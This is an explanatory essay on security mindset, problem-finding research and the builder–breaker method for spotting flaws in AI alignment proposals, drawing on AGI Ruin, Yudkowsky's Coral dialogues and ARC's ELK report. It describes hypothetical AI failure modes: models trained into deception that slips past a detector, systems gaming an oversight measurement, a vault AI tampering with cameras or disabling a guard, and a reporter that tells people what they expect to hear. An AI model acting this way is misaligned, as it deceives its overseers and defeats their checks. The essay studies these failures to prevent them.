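# Security mindset and builder–breaker exercises for training people to find problems in AI alignment proposals

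## What ability are these exercises meant to train?

AI alignment is research on how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. Much of it consists of alignment proposals, which are plans for building or training such a system. Some failures of a plan would appear only once the system is powerful, so researchers try to work them out on paper first. Some researchers think this is the scarce skill in their field and have proposed ways to practise it. These include adopting security mindset, a habit of thought from computer security; playing the builder–breaker game, in which the builder proposes a method and the breaker describes a case where it fails; and following routines for attacking their own plans.

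The skill is spotting flaws like the one in this example. Suppose a laboratory worries that its model might deceive people. Its researchers build a detector that reads the model's internal activity and raises an alarm at signs of deception, then train the model by rewarding it whenever the alarm stays silent. After a while the alarm hardly ever goes off. But the model can keep the alarm silent either by deceiving less or by deceiving in ways the detector misses. Training rewards both equally, so the silence is poor evidence of honesty. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) lists this flaw as point 27 of 43 in *AGI Ruin*.

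A reader who has never thought about AI can follow that objection in a minute and agree with it, but many such readers probably would not have raised it themselves if the story had stopped at the silent alarm.

### Three levels of flaw-finding

A failure mode is a specific way a proposal could go wrong. Problem-finding means coming up with a failure mode or research problem oneself, rather than solving one that someone else has set. It comes in degrees, and the example contains three.

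The least demanding ability is recognition, which means judging whether a flaw that someone else has stated is real. Finding a flaw on request is harder, because the reader gets the detector plan with the question "what could go wrong with this?" and has to supply the objection. The most demanding ability is finding a flaw unprompted, when nobody has said that a flaw exists, what kind it is, or that anyone should look for one. For example, the laboratory might ask an engineer only to estimate how much compute the detector needs, and the engineer might come back with the objection about training.

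Success at recognition is weak evidence of the other two abilities. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in almost every domain of research and development, verifying work is much easier than generating it. He offers this as a reason for hope about people checking the work of AI systems, but it is less encouraging when the task is finding flaws, because a person can agree with every objection on a list and still be unable to come up with another.

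Finding flaws unprompted is also awkward to train or test, because telling people to look for flaws is itself a prompt. People in these exercises practise finding flaws on request, and the hope is that they will later do so habitually without being asked.

### Yudkowsky's claim

In June 2022, Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that very powerful AI will kill everyone. Most of the points are technical, but the last few concern the people working on the problem. In those, he says the field lacks the ability to find flaws unprompted.

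Yudkowsky starts from how people usually learn that a problem is hard. A young scientist begins full of hope, ignores warnings from older colleagues, sees the theory fail, and eventually becomes one of the veterans who give the warnings. This cycle is tolerable in most fields. In point 37, Yudkowsky argues that it doesn't work when the first major failure kills everyone, because nobody survives to learn from it. Researchers would have to foresee the difficulties that they would normally learn about from experience.

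In point 39 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Eliezer Yudkowsky says that he worked out his list "using the null string as input", meaning without anyone else's argument to prompt him. He has little hope of real alignment work from people who waited for someone else to persuade them. He calls the ability to notice lethal difficulties on one's own "an opaque piece of cognitive machinery to me" and does not know how to train it into others. He guesses that it is related to security mindset, refusing to play out scripts, and being able to operate in a field that is in chaos. He also does not expect to find it by hiring celebrated people from other fields (point 40), because their achievements usually come from fields where results quickly show who was right, and they may do less well without such feedback.

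In point 41 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", Yudkowsky says that reading the list and agreeing with it does not make someone a core alignment researcher. A peer of its author could have written it from scratch without prompting. He grants that parts of his analysis must be mistaken, and says that noticing and fixing those mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. As evidence that this ability is rare, he notes that nobody else published such a list during the five years or so that he left it unwritten. He allows that others may have known all of it but been unable to write it up comprehensibly, though he gives this explanation little weight. In point 43, he says that in a world that survives, key people look for flaws in their own plans, rather than treating it as their job to propose solutions and somebody else's job to refute them.

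How much this ability matters depends on how much researchers can learn from non-fatal failures. Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expects experiments, toy models of alignment failures and ordinary trial and error to teach them a good deal beforehand. He too thinks that some of the highest-level questions will force people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. But in his view foresight is one source of knowledge among several, so a shortage of it would be bad but not fatal.

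### Does the missing list show a missing ability?

Point 41 moves from "nobody published this" to "almost nobody could have written it", and that step drew objections straight away.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, replied under the post that the complaint was unfair. He argued that no two people would list the same thoughts, because so many bear on alignment. He added that several of Yudkowsky's points answer particular bad plans, and there are too many bad plans for anyone to have rebutted each in advance. Hubinger then matched the technical points to earlier texts, claiming that he, Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea. He traced one of these ideas, the flaw in the detector plan, to a research agenda on verifying whether a model is acceptable.

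To check his own matching, he picked three points at random, replaced one that only answered a bad plan, and quoted in full the earlier passages he had matched to them. Another commenter more or less accepted two of the matches but thought the third was far from a match. Hubinger's passage was about whether training an AI to imitate human language would be competitive with other methods, whereas Yudkowsky's point was that good enough imitation requires dangerous thinking inside the machine. Publications are therefore a rough measure of people's ability to find flaws, because even with the texts side by side, two informed readers could disagree about whether someone had already noticed a given flaw or had only written about the same topic.

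Yudkowsky answered by inviting Hubinger to name difficulties that the list had left out, with bonus points for any that Yudkowsky had not invented himself. Hubinger gave five off the top of his head. One was that nobody can verify a model's safety without access to its training process, however good their tools for inspecting it, because a deceptive model could hide its deception cryptographically. Yudkowsky encouraged him to keep going for as long as he could and turn his answers into a post, but said his own list had been an attempt to cover more central difficulties.

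This is about as close as the dispute came to an experiment. Hubinger could clearly find failure modes quickly when asked. The exchange doesn't show whether he could find them unprompted, since Yudkowsky had just asked, though he had presumably already thought of any answers he gave off the top of his head. One commenter thought Yudkowsky's real complaint was that other people's work, including an influential paper Hubinger had co-written, was good but seemed prompted, and that nobody else was adding new items to the list on their own initiative.

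Yudkowsky himself may not meet that standard. Someone in the same discussion remarked that the "null string" story fits poorly with his "Coming of Age" essays, an autobiographical series about how his views on AI had changed. Yudkowsky responded by narrowing the claim. He wrote that he had started from a "nearly empty string of uncommon social inputs", together with all sorts of empirical inputs, some of them other people's observations. He also named five writers, among them the roboticist Hans Moravec and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who could count as social inputs telling him that the subject was important. The revised claim is still strong, because being told that a subject is important is very different from being told that a particular plan has a flaw. But it describes someone whom others had pointed in the right direction, which a training programme can also do.

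Christiano rejects point 41 outright. He regards Yudkowsky's list as rhetoric or teaching material that collects points people had made before, and he sees no reason why other researchers should have made such a document a priority. In his opinion, the ideas that look important in it reflect Yudkowsky's particular interests, and more careful arguments about more important difficulties already existed elsewhere. His example is his own centre's report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. By his count, the report describes at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the twenty or so technical ones in Yudkowsky's list, and about half of the ten overlap with those.

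One of the ten concerns an AI that people train to answer questions by rewarding answers that human judges approve. Where the judges make mistakes, the AI learns the mistakes. The obvious repair is to train only on questions that the judges get right. But an AI that understands the world already contains a model of how humans think, so it can still do well in training by predicting what a human would say. It will then give wrong answers to questions that humans get wrong. Finding this problem required looking past the obvious repair, which is the kind of step that Yudkowsky says he cannot find in others.

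Christiano's post also contains 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky, most of them about claims in Yudkowsky's list. If noticing flaws in the list takes the same ability as writing it, as point 41 claims, and some of these disagreements are right, then at least one person besides Yudkowsky has that ability. This evidence is again weaker because the list prompted Christiano's reply.

People also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to ability. Under Christiano's post, one reader mentioned writing a private list of disagreements when *AGI Ruin* came out. Yudkowsky asked why it had stayed private, and wondered whether people had worried about how others would receive their disagreement until Christiano went first. He thought the same mechanism might explain why the whole field's tone shifted so quickly after he said publicly that everybody was going to die. This is a plausible explanation of why people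 might see a problem and say nothing, and it counts against his own inference in point 41. Another commenter pointed to a somewhat similar list of their own, and to a 2004 message arguing against a plan by Yudkowsky's own institute to build a safe AI.

The silence is therefore weak evidence of inability. There is better support for the milder claim that few researchers do this work well. Hubinger's defence credits every core idea to one of four people, and Christiano agrees that relatively few researchers work effectively on the technical problems that matter most for existential risk. He thinks this is mainly because researchers drift towards tractable work and are not picky about which problems it helps with. Yudkowsky also complains that researchers prefer problems on which they can appear to succeed, but he thinks they lack an ability as well. The usefulness of exercises depends largely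 on who is right. If researchers could find the serious flaws but have little reason to try, offering money and status would help more than practice. If they cannot find them, practice at least addresses the right problem, although Yudkowsky knows of no practice that works.

### Problem-finding among art students

Psychologists were studying the difference between finding and solving problems long before this dispute, and without AI in mind. A common example in their literature is a group of travellers with a flat tyre and no jack. If they ask where to get a jack, they face a long walk, but if they ask how to raise the car, they may notice that the barn beside the road has a pulley for lifting hay. According to the education site edCircuit, the psychologist Jacob Getzels called the problems a solver is given "presented problems". He and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi wanted to see what people do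 when nobody gives them a problem.

Their best-known study began at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago in the 1960s and became the basis of their 1976 book *The Creative Vision*. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, 31 art students came one at a time into a studio containing 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism. Each student had an hour to choose some of the objects, arrange them on an empty table and draw them, while a researcher watched and took notes. About half treated the drawing as a problem to solve. They chose quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour refining it. The others spent much of their time looking for a problem worth drawing. They handled and rearranged the objects, changed materials, erased and started again, some for as long as 50 minutes, and then had to hurry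 to finish.

According to *Problem finding in art*, a summary from the Dutch arts university HKU, Csikszentmihalyi then hung the drawings without names and asked five professors to rate their creativity. The explorers' drawings scored far higher.

Five years after the students graduated, the researchers asked about their gallery shows, dealers, sales and museum collections. Sawyer reports that they traced 27 of the students, that the explorers were far more successful, and that eight of the 11 students who had explored least had given up art. Other accounts differ on details. HKU says the researchers traced all 31 students and about half had left art, while edCircuit places the follow-ups seven years after the experiment and again eleven years later. If about half of the whole group did leave art, then a little over a third of the remaining students left, compared with nearly three quarters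 of the 11. That gap is large, but the group is so small that chance could account for a good part of it.

The study's design is more useful than its career figures for understanding flaw-finding. The researchers asked only for a drawing, so the exploring was unprompted in roughly the sense Yudkowsky cares about, and an observer could still time it. One could study alignment researchers the same way by giving them a flawed proposal along with an unrelated task and noting who raises the flaw.

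An art student who keeps rearranging objects is looking for something interesting to draw, while a critic of an alignment proposal is looking for a way it fails. The study provides no evidence that people who are good at one are good at the other. The professors and critics who judged the art may also favour the kind of work that exploring produces. Finally, the students worked in their own styles and were not assigned to explore, so talent or commitment to art may explain both why some took longer to start drawing and why they later succeeded as artists.

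*The Relationship between Problem-Finding and Originality, Craftsmanship and Aesthetic Value* (Moore, 1982) applied the same procedure to two groups of middle-school writers, and HKU describes a 1985 publication by Moore as replicating the result. This extends the finding from drawing to writing, but it too concerns a style the pupils already had. Sawyer, whose doctoral adviser was Csikszentmihalyi, interviewed art and design teachers and judged that the best of them teach their students to work in the exploring way. He does not report a comparison with students who learnt another way.

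## How does security mindset differ from ordinary paranoia?

Yudkowsky guessed that finding flaws unprompted is related to security mindset. In the broad sense common in computer security, the term means the habit of seeing how things could fail and how someone could make them fail. Yudkowsky also uses it more narrowly, for the skill of removing the assumptions that a system's safety depends on.

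The security expert Bruce Schneier gave two much-quoted examples of the broad sense in *The Security Mindset* (March 2008). He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found no ants, only a card for telling the company where to post them. The friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. His other example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought a better idea would be to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

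Neither trick requires technical knowledge. The ant company assumes that whoever fills in the card wants the ants, and anyone who trusts SmartWater assumes that whoever painted it on an object owns that object. Schneier claims that good security professionals constantly notice such openings and can't help it, while most people, including engineers, think about how to make things work.

Several readers replied that good engineers think about failure too. One described an engineer who joins two expensive castings with a bolt weak enough to break before the castings do. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as floods and lightning, whereas security people plan for someone trying to cause the failure. He added that unintended failures are often far more likely, so in practice listening to the engineer can be better.

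Schneier often wondered how much of the security mindset is innate, and thought it far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. But he praised a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. One student there had picked up her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and then wondered who else could have done the same. He also said that anyone can exercise the mindset by trying to look at the world as an attacker would. He gave no measurements of how teachable the mindset is, so these are an experienced practitioner's impressions.

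### Yudkowsky's three groups

Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (MIRI, November 2017) distinguishes these two skills through a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional who mostly speaks for him. Coral sorts people into three groups.

Happy innocents imagine how their system will work and don't ask how it might fail. Coral's example is an amateur who invents a cipher that combines the data with a short password repeated over and over. Professionals consider this about the worst cipher there is. Even when pressed to say what could go wrong, the inventor can't think like someone trying to break the cipher, and may answer that it is so strong that a user who loses the password will never recover the data.

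Ordinary paranoids imagine attacks, including strange and clever ones, and block each one they imagine. Yudkowsky thinks many programmers can do this and that practice helps. He counts Schneier's ant and SmartWater examples as ordinary paranoia that shows how far someone can twist their perspective to invent an attack.

People in the last group have a deeper skill, which Coral describes as defending against mistakes in one's own assumptions. They see a system's security as resting on a safety story. This is the chain of factual claims used to conclude that the system is safe, and they try to reduce the number of claims it needs. Yudkowsky suggests writing the story out as practice, though he is only guessing that this helps.

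He says that the division is his own. Security professionals already value both kinds of thinking, and he adds the idea that ordinary paranoia is a separate and easier stage. Other people mostly don't make this distinction. The wiki of LessWrong, a forum where much of this discussion took place, defines *Security Mindset* broadly, as a tendency to look out for exploits, and illustrates it with the ants.

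Yudkowsky expects people with ordinary paranoia, like those with security mindset, to raise objections without being asked. The two groups differ in what they do next. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017), Coral says that someone who doesn't spontaneously show even ordinary paranoia cannot do security at all. Her example is Mr Topaz, whose company is building drones that buy and sell goods. When Amber worries that someone might trick the drones into handing over money, he replies that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone.

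### Protecting a password

Yudkowsky's main example is a computer that checks users' passwords. The simplest design keeps the passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid realises that an attacker might read this file, so they hide it in a specially protected part of the disk. The design then depends on nobody getting past the protection. But the protective code is new and rarely run, so it may well contain bugs, and there may be some way to read the disk without going through that code.

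Amber proposes encrypting the file. The computer still has to decrypt the passwords to check them, so it must keep the decryption key somewhere. The assumption that nobody can read the file has become the assumption that nobody can read both the file and the key. Amber thinks this is safer because the attacker now has two things to steal.

Coral asks why she doesn't go on to encrypt the key, hide the key to that, and continue until there are seven keys in seven places. All seven would be on the same disk, so the thefts would not be independent. An attacker who has already found the file and the first key has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can then read the other keys as well. If the thefts were independent and each had, say, a one in ten chance of success, an attacker would get all seven keys only once in ten million tries. But if there is, say, a one in a hundred chance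 that a way to read the disk directly exists, the chance of losing everything is at least one in a hundred, however many keys there are. Each hiding place also needs its own code, and the code for the fourth key could contain the bug that exposes the disk.

Engineers call this common-mode failure. An article in ACM Queue, a computing magazine, traces it to "underappreciated mutual dependence" and quotes the US standards agency NIST as saying that redundancy is necessary but not sufficient for tolerating faults. Hiding several keys is a good idea when they really are independent. One reader of the dialogue pointed to secret sharing, a cryptographic method that splits a key into pieces for different people to guard, so that a thief has to steal most or all of the pieces.

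In Coral's own solution, the computer stores a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file gets only hashes, and typing a hash into the login page doesn't work because the computer hashes it again. The argument that the system is secure no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file.

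The security argument for hashing passwords still depends on other assumptions. The hash function has to be hard to reverse, users have to choose passwords that are hard to guess, and nobody can be reading the computer's memory while a user logs in. Password strength matters a lot once someone has stolen the password file, because the thief can test guesses on their own machine without the login page slowing them down. A former security consultant who replied to the dialogue estimated that the thief would then crack passwords with less than 45 bits of entropy (fewer than about 35 trillion equally likely possibilities). Yudkowsky doesn't claim that the hash makes the system completely secure, and he keeps the file protection as a second line of defence in case the hash is broken. He also adds a salt, a random string that goes into each hash so that a thief has to attack each user's password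 separately.

The hash replaces a doubtful assumption with a better one. Counting assumptions is only a rough guide to whether a change is an improvement, as Yudkowsky acknowledges in saying that two true assumptions are better than one false one.

### Harmless failures

The deeper skill also changes how someone reacts to a fault that seems not to matter. Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ed Felten. McGee (2008) noted in *Designing with harmless failures in mind* that Felten was adding to Schneier's essay. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails often gave the sender's address as donotreply@donotreply.com. They didn't own that domain, and presumably thought that replies would go nowhere. Then somebody registered it and began receiving the replies, including automatic notices about misaddressed emails. Some of these notices contained the original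 message, which could be a bank statement or information about military bases in Iraq.

A company could have avoided this by thinking hard about what might arrive at that address and realising that some of it was sensitive. It could also have decided that sending mail to a domain it didn't control was bad practice, even if no one could name the harm. Felten prefers the second approach because it doesn't depend on the company being clever. In Yudkowsky's version, an ordinary paranoid may think of someone registering the domain but dismiss the worry as unlikely. Someone with the deeper skill notices the assumption that replies go nowhere and looks for a design that doesn't need it, such as one that leaves the original text out of the automatic notices.

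Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to crashes. An ordinary paranoid who learns that some input crashes the operating system considers this less serious than data theft, and wants proof that an attacker could use it to steal something. Someone with the deeper skill reasons that nothing in that part of the program was supposed to be able to crash the system, so their model of the program is wrong and they don't know what else the program might do.

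Yudkowsky's example is OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, whose developers he says treat any bug that could crash it as a critical hole. An OpenBSD enthusiast objected, in a comment that a friend posted, that the system often crashes on purpose. It shuts down programs that break certain rules, where other systems let them continue, and it sometimes halts itself because a restart deprives an attacker of what they have learnt so far. The correction is fair, but Yudkowsky's argument still holds in a narrower form, in which only an unexpected crash is evidence of a false belief about the system.

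This way of working slows development and limits what a system can do. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Coral says that OpenBSD can't do a tenth of what the more popular Ubuntu does, because its developers can't review that much code. She expects a new kind of secure system to take at least two extra years or 50 per cent more development time, whichever is less, and considers even that very optimistic. She accepts that it's reasonable to fix bugs as they turn up if a product handles nothing valuable and can't hurt anyone.

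### Why the search matters more than the enemy

Amber asks why security needs different methods from ordinary debugging, since programmers already try to stop their systems from doing unexpected things. Coral answers with the example of a program that receives one kilobyte of input at a time. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, the bad inputs are still only one in 10²³⁰⁰ of the total. A computer that tried a billion random inputs per second would take about 10²²⁹¹ seconds on average to hit a bad one, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

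Someone who understands the program doesn't have to try inputs at random. They might notice that the programmer forgot to limit the length of an input, so a long enough one overflows into neighbouring memory and makes the computer run the attacker's instructions. They can then write such an input directly. Working this way, they may find a fault in an afternoon that ordinary use would never reveal.

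Amber concludes that the difficulty comes from facing an opponent who may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral says this is almost right, but the opponent's intelligence wouldn't matter if the program had no bad inputs. The problem is hard because of optimisation, meaning any process that selects for particular outcomes and so pushes the system into states it would almost never reach by accident. An attacker is one example, but the process needn't involve a person or any intent to harm.

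The deception detector in *AGI Ruin* can fail without an enemy, because training a model against the detector can select for deception that it misses. A detector that worked well on models not trained against it may then do badly, for the same reason that random tests are a poor guide to how a program will hold up under attack. The figure of 10¹⁰⁰ bad inputs is invented, and nobody knows the corresponding figure for an AI system, but the argument holds as long as bad cases are rare in ordinary testing and a search can find them.

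### Safe at any speed of self-improvement

Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue to give his own example about AI. He was talking with someone about how to measure the rate of improvement inside a growing AI system, so that it wouldn't do too much thinking unsupervised if a breakthrough came overnight. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would gain power that fast. Yudkowsky replied that it shouldn't be anyone's job to guess the speed, and that designers have written the wrong code if people's safety depends on a certain speed being impossible.

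He would have the system measure its improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer has checked what happened. It would then make no difference whether the improvement took a month or a millisecond. He would also have the system wait for an operator to approve each new capability. Safety would then not depend on the operator's reaction time, as it would if the operator had to watch attentively and press a stop button before a disaster unfolded, much as password security doesn't depend on keeping the password file secret once the computer stores only hashes.

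As with the hash, some assumptions remain, here that the measurement captures the improvement that matters and that the suspension works. Yudkowsky admits that some other mistake might keep the system from working as intended, but he considers that a better problem than a design that hurts people even when it works. The detector example suggests that the problem may still be large. If anything in training rewards low readings on the measurement, a capable system may learn to produce them while improving as fast as before.

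He goes further and argues that if an AI would hurt people on gaining unlimited power in a millisecond, it is in some sense already trying to hurt them and fails only for lack of ability. He wants designers to make sure that an AI never searches for ways to do harm, instead of relying on the search to find nothing. This goal is demanding, and the dialogue contains no method for reaching it. Some researchers also question whether habits from computer security suit machine learning at all.

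### Are these two skills or one?

Amber twice says that the difference seems to her to be one of cleverness, not kind. Coral concedes that "real-world categories are often fuzzy", but still thinks there are two kinds of thinking. As evidence, she cites the rule on many websites that passwords must mix capitals, digits and symbols. This rule accepts "rA1nbow!" and rejects "correct horse battery staple", although the latter is harder to guess. She suspects that the people who popularised the rule were trying to block one imagined attack, while the person who thought of measuring a password's entropy had asked what makes passwords hard to guess in general.

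One reader, who had recently taken a university course in computer security, wasn't convinced and guessed that ordinary paranoia and its deeper form lie on a continuum. He pointed out that checking a password for symbols is much easier to program than measuring its entropy. Entropy depends on how the user chose the password, and the program has only the password itself. A random generator could have produced ten letter "a"s in a row, though it probably didn't. A programmer who understood all this might still write the symbol rule because it was quick, so the rule is poor evidence of how the programmer thinks.

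The same reader reported that exam scores in his course had a single peak, whereas he would have expected two if people either have the ability or lack it. This is also weak evidence, because the exam may not have tested the deeper skill, and if that skill is as rare as Yudkowsky believes, too few people in one class would have it to form a second peak.

Yudkowsky's own examples can also fit either side of his distinction. The ant farm example works equally well as a false assumption about who fills in the card. Another reader thought the donotreply.com attack was fairly straightforward and should have been caught by ordinary paranoia. *Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange*, a study of posts on two question-and-answer sites, found that developers as a group both questioned assumptions and thought like attackers, but it doesn't show whether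 the same individuals did both. A direct test would score people separately on inventing attacks and on redesigning systems to need fewer assumptions, then check how closely the scores correlate.

Commenters on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* mostly argued about Coral's bolder claim that both skills are separate from intelligence and from programming ability. Coral reasons that the internet would otherwise be far more secure. But companies may have insecure software because security doesn't pay. A commenter who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy asked whether lax security might be a reasonable choice for firms where fraud is only a tiny share of costs. The internet's poor security therefore doesn't show whether companies lack the ability or the incentive to improve it. Yudkowsky's argument from the missing list has the same problem.

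Coral also says that a project like Mr Topaz's is hopeless unless someone with the deeper skill helps lead it from the start. A critic in the discussion offered PayPal as a counterexample. PayPal succeeded largely because it was good at fighting fraud, though its founders didn't know at the start that they would need to be. The critic asked whether Yudkowsky would credit Max Levchin, one of the founders, with security mindset. If so, the case shows only that someone can have the skill before knowing that a project needs it. PayPal could also lose money, see how, and improve. Coral advises people in new territory to plan for what they will do after their first try fails. The case is more encouraging for systems that allow a second try than for the kind of AI failure Yudkowsky fears.

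The critic's other case was Qubes, an operating system that runs programs in separate virtual machines. Coral had insisted that developers must build everything an attacker can reach, directly or indirectly, to a high standard. With Qubes, to a first approximation, only the software that separates the machines has to be correct. Another commenter replied that Qubes works because its designers put security ahead of speed and convenience from the beginning, and that it can't help if the flaw is in the program that holds the valuable data. The case counts against Coral's rule, but it also illustrates the deeper skill, since the designers no longer needed to assume that every program is free of bugs.

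A defender of the dialogue, who had discussed it with Yudkowsky before publication, agreed that Yudkowsky hadn't given much evidence that the skill is often untrainable. That seems right. The password example shows that removing an assumption can be much better than blocking attacks one at a time, which is useful to know even if both use the same ability to different degrees. But it doesn't show that most people can't learn to remove assumptions this way.

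### How security professionals describe the mindset

For *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified with a minimal description of the mindset, and looked for themes in their answers instead of arguing from examples. They noted that the term has no common definition, although some employers want to hire people who have the mindset.

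The researchers concluded that the mindset has three connected parts, which develop in different ways. Monitoring means watching for things that seem off, investigating means looking into an oddity until it reveals a flaw, and evaluating means judging how much the flaw matters in a larger context. In the car dealership example, the student monitors when she notices that a last name was enough, investigates when she works out how a thief could exploit this, and evaluates when she asks whether the dealership has good reason to accept the risk.

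These parts don't match Yudkowsky's division. Monitoring is close to noticing problems unprompted, which he says the alignment field lacks. But all three parts concern finding and judging flaws, and none involves redesigning a system to remove an assumption. Evaluating even resembles the triage he associates with ordinary paranoids, who deal with the most likely problems first. Good professionals presumably have to do some triage too, because their time is limited.

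The study can't settle whether Yudkowsky's deeper skill exists, though. Schoenmakers and colleagues chose people who already believed they had the mindset, and interviewed them instead of testing them. They had no comparison group, so we can't tell whether other programmers would describe their work differently, or whether the interviewees find more flaws than their colleagues.

The interviews are more informative about the mindset's drawbacks. Participants mostly spoke well of it, but they mentioned pressure on their mental health, tension at work and harm to personal relationships. Earlier writing had left these out, though readers of Schneier's essay had complained of similar things in 2008. One said he wanted people to be annoyed about the poor security he warned them of, but they told him that only a criminal would think like that.

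These costs matter for training because a habit that works unprompted may be hard to switch off and may also get in the way of building things. Emmett Shear, a programmer who had founded his own company and was responsible for both building its product and securing it, commented on the same essay that he couldn't do both on the same day. Trying to gave him a headache and never worked.

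## How does the builder–breaker game work in research on eliciting latent knowledge?

The builder–breaker game separates the two jobs that Shear couldn't do on the same day. Two people can take turns as builder and breaker, or one person can switch between the roles.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the builder–breaker game to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is to get an AI system to report honestly what it knows. This is the Alignment Research Center report that Christiano compared with Yudkowsky's list. It works through nine proposals and describes how each could fail.

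### The diamond in the vault

The example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that its owners can't work out how to operate it against a clever thief, so they have an AI system do it. The owners watch the room through a camera.

The main part of the system is a predictor. It takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera would show if the vault took those actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage gets the best rating from that model.

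The footage looks equally good whether the diamond is safe, a thief has left a convincing fake on the pedestal, or something has rigged the camera to keep showing the diamond. Because the search selects for good footage, it may settle on a plan that rigs the camera, even if such plans are rare and nobody wanted one. Coral warned about this kind of selection in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

More cameras would make cheating harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool every camera, and the owners would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. Sending a guard to check the room has the same weakness, because in the worst case the system incapacitates the guard and writes the guard's report itself.

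They look inside the predictor instead. If a thief is going to rig the camera, the predictor has to account for the rigging to get the later footage right, so its calculations must contain information about the rigging. That information is the latent knowledge. The plan is to attach a reporter, an extra part of the network that has access to those calculations and answers questions in plain language. If the owners asked whether the diamond was still on the pedestal, an honest "no" would be enough, even if they didn't understand how the theft worked.

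### Two reporters with the same training score

The builder first proposes training the reporter on questions that people can answer. A weak AI operates the vault, so any tampering is clumsy enough for people to see what happened. They label each case, and training rewards the reporter for matching their labels. The builder hopes that a reporter trained on easy questions will also answer hard ones honestly.

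To show how this could fail, the breaker has to describe how the predictor works and how people think. Christiano and colleagues suppose that both use Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and a probability for each possible value of a variable given the values of the variables it depends on. Someone who knows some of the values can use the net to work out how likely the others are. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" or "in a robber's bag".

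The builder wants training to produce the direct translator, a reporter that checks where the diamond is according to the predictor's variables and converts the result into the person's terms. The breaker describes another reporter, the human simulator, which takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them.

The table shows how each reporter answers the question "Is the diamond in the vault?", assuming that a tampered camera shows a convincing picture of the diamond whether or not the diamond is there.

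| Camera | Diamond | Footage | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Present | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest | Absent | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Tampered with | Present | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tampered with | Absent | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

The reporters give the same answer in every case that the person labels correctly, including the one where the person is right only by luck. They give different answers when a tampered camera hides a theft, but the person labels that case incorrectly. If asked whether the camera had been tampered with, the reporters would give different answers in both tampered cases, but the person would get both wrong too. If the tampering is clumsy enough for a person to notice, both reporters mention it.

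Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the labels. On correctly labelled cases the two reporters have the same loss, so the labels don't determine which one training will produce. If the hidden theft were added to the training data, it would be wrongly labelled "yes", and training would favour the human simulator by penalising the direct translator's correct answer. Christiano and his co-authors mostly set labelling mistakes aside, since the human simulator is a problem even without them.

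### The rules

That was one round of the game. Each round has the same steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a test case, including how the predictor works and how people reason.
3. The builder describes the reporter that they hope training will produce in that case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can dispute the story by asking for more detail, pointing out a contradiction, or arguing that training would produce the good reporter after all.

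If the builder wins this argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs another strategy, but can often try to improve the desired reporter first, for example by borrowing an idea from the bad one.

The breaker has to show that the model gives a clearly wrong answer to a question it understands, despite knowing better. The model probably understands the question if it can predict how people would use the words in it. It probably knows better if it correctly predicts the effects of an event while denying that the event happened. Swapping the diamond for a fake and stealing the original makes a clear case, but replacing the diamond's carbon atoms one at a time over many years doesn't, because people could disagree about whether the original diamond was still there. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on human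 judgement about whether a case is clear enough.

The breaker can also win by showing that a solution needs too much computation. Training an AI with the solution should take only slightly more computation than training the same AI without it, because otherwise developers would have an incentive to leave it out.

Under the game's worst-case standard, the breaker can defeat a proposal with any coherent counterexample, however improbable, and the builder can't reply that the case is unrealistic. Christiano and his co-authors admit, for example, that a real network won't be one neat Bayes net. But a predictor could work that way without contradicting logic or physics, and they require the strategy to succeed if it does.

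The players still use some judgement about which stories to consider. For example, they ignore the possibility of a reporter that answers every question correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it outputs "banana". They expect ordinary methods of discouraging needlessly odd behaviour in training to get rid of this.

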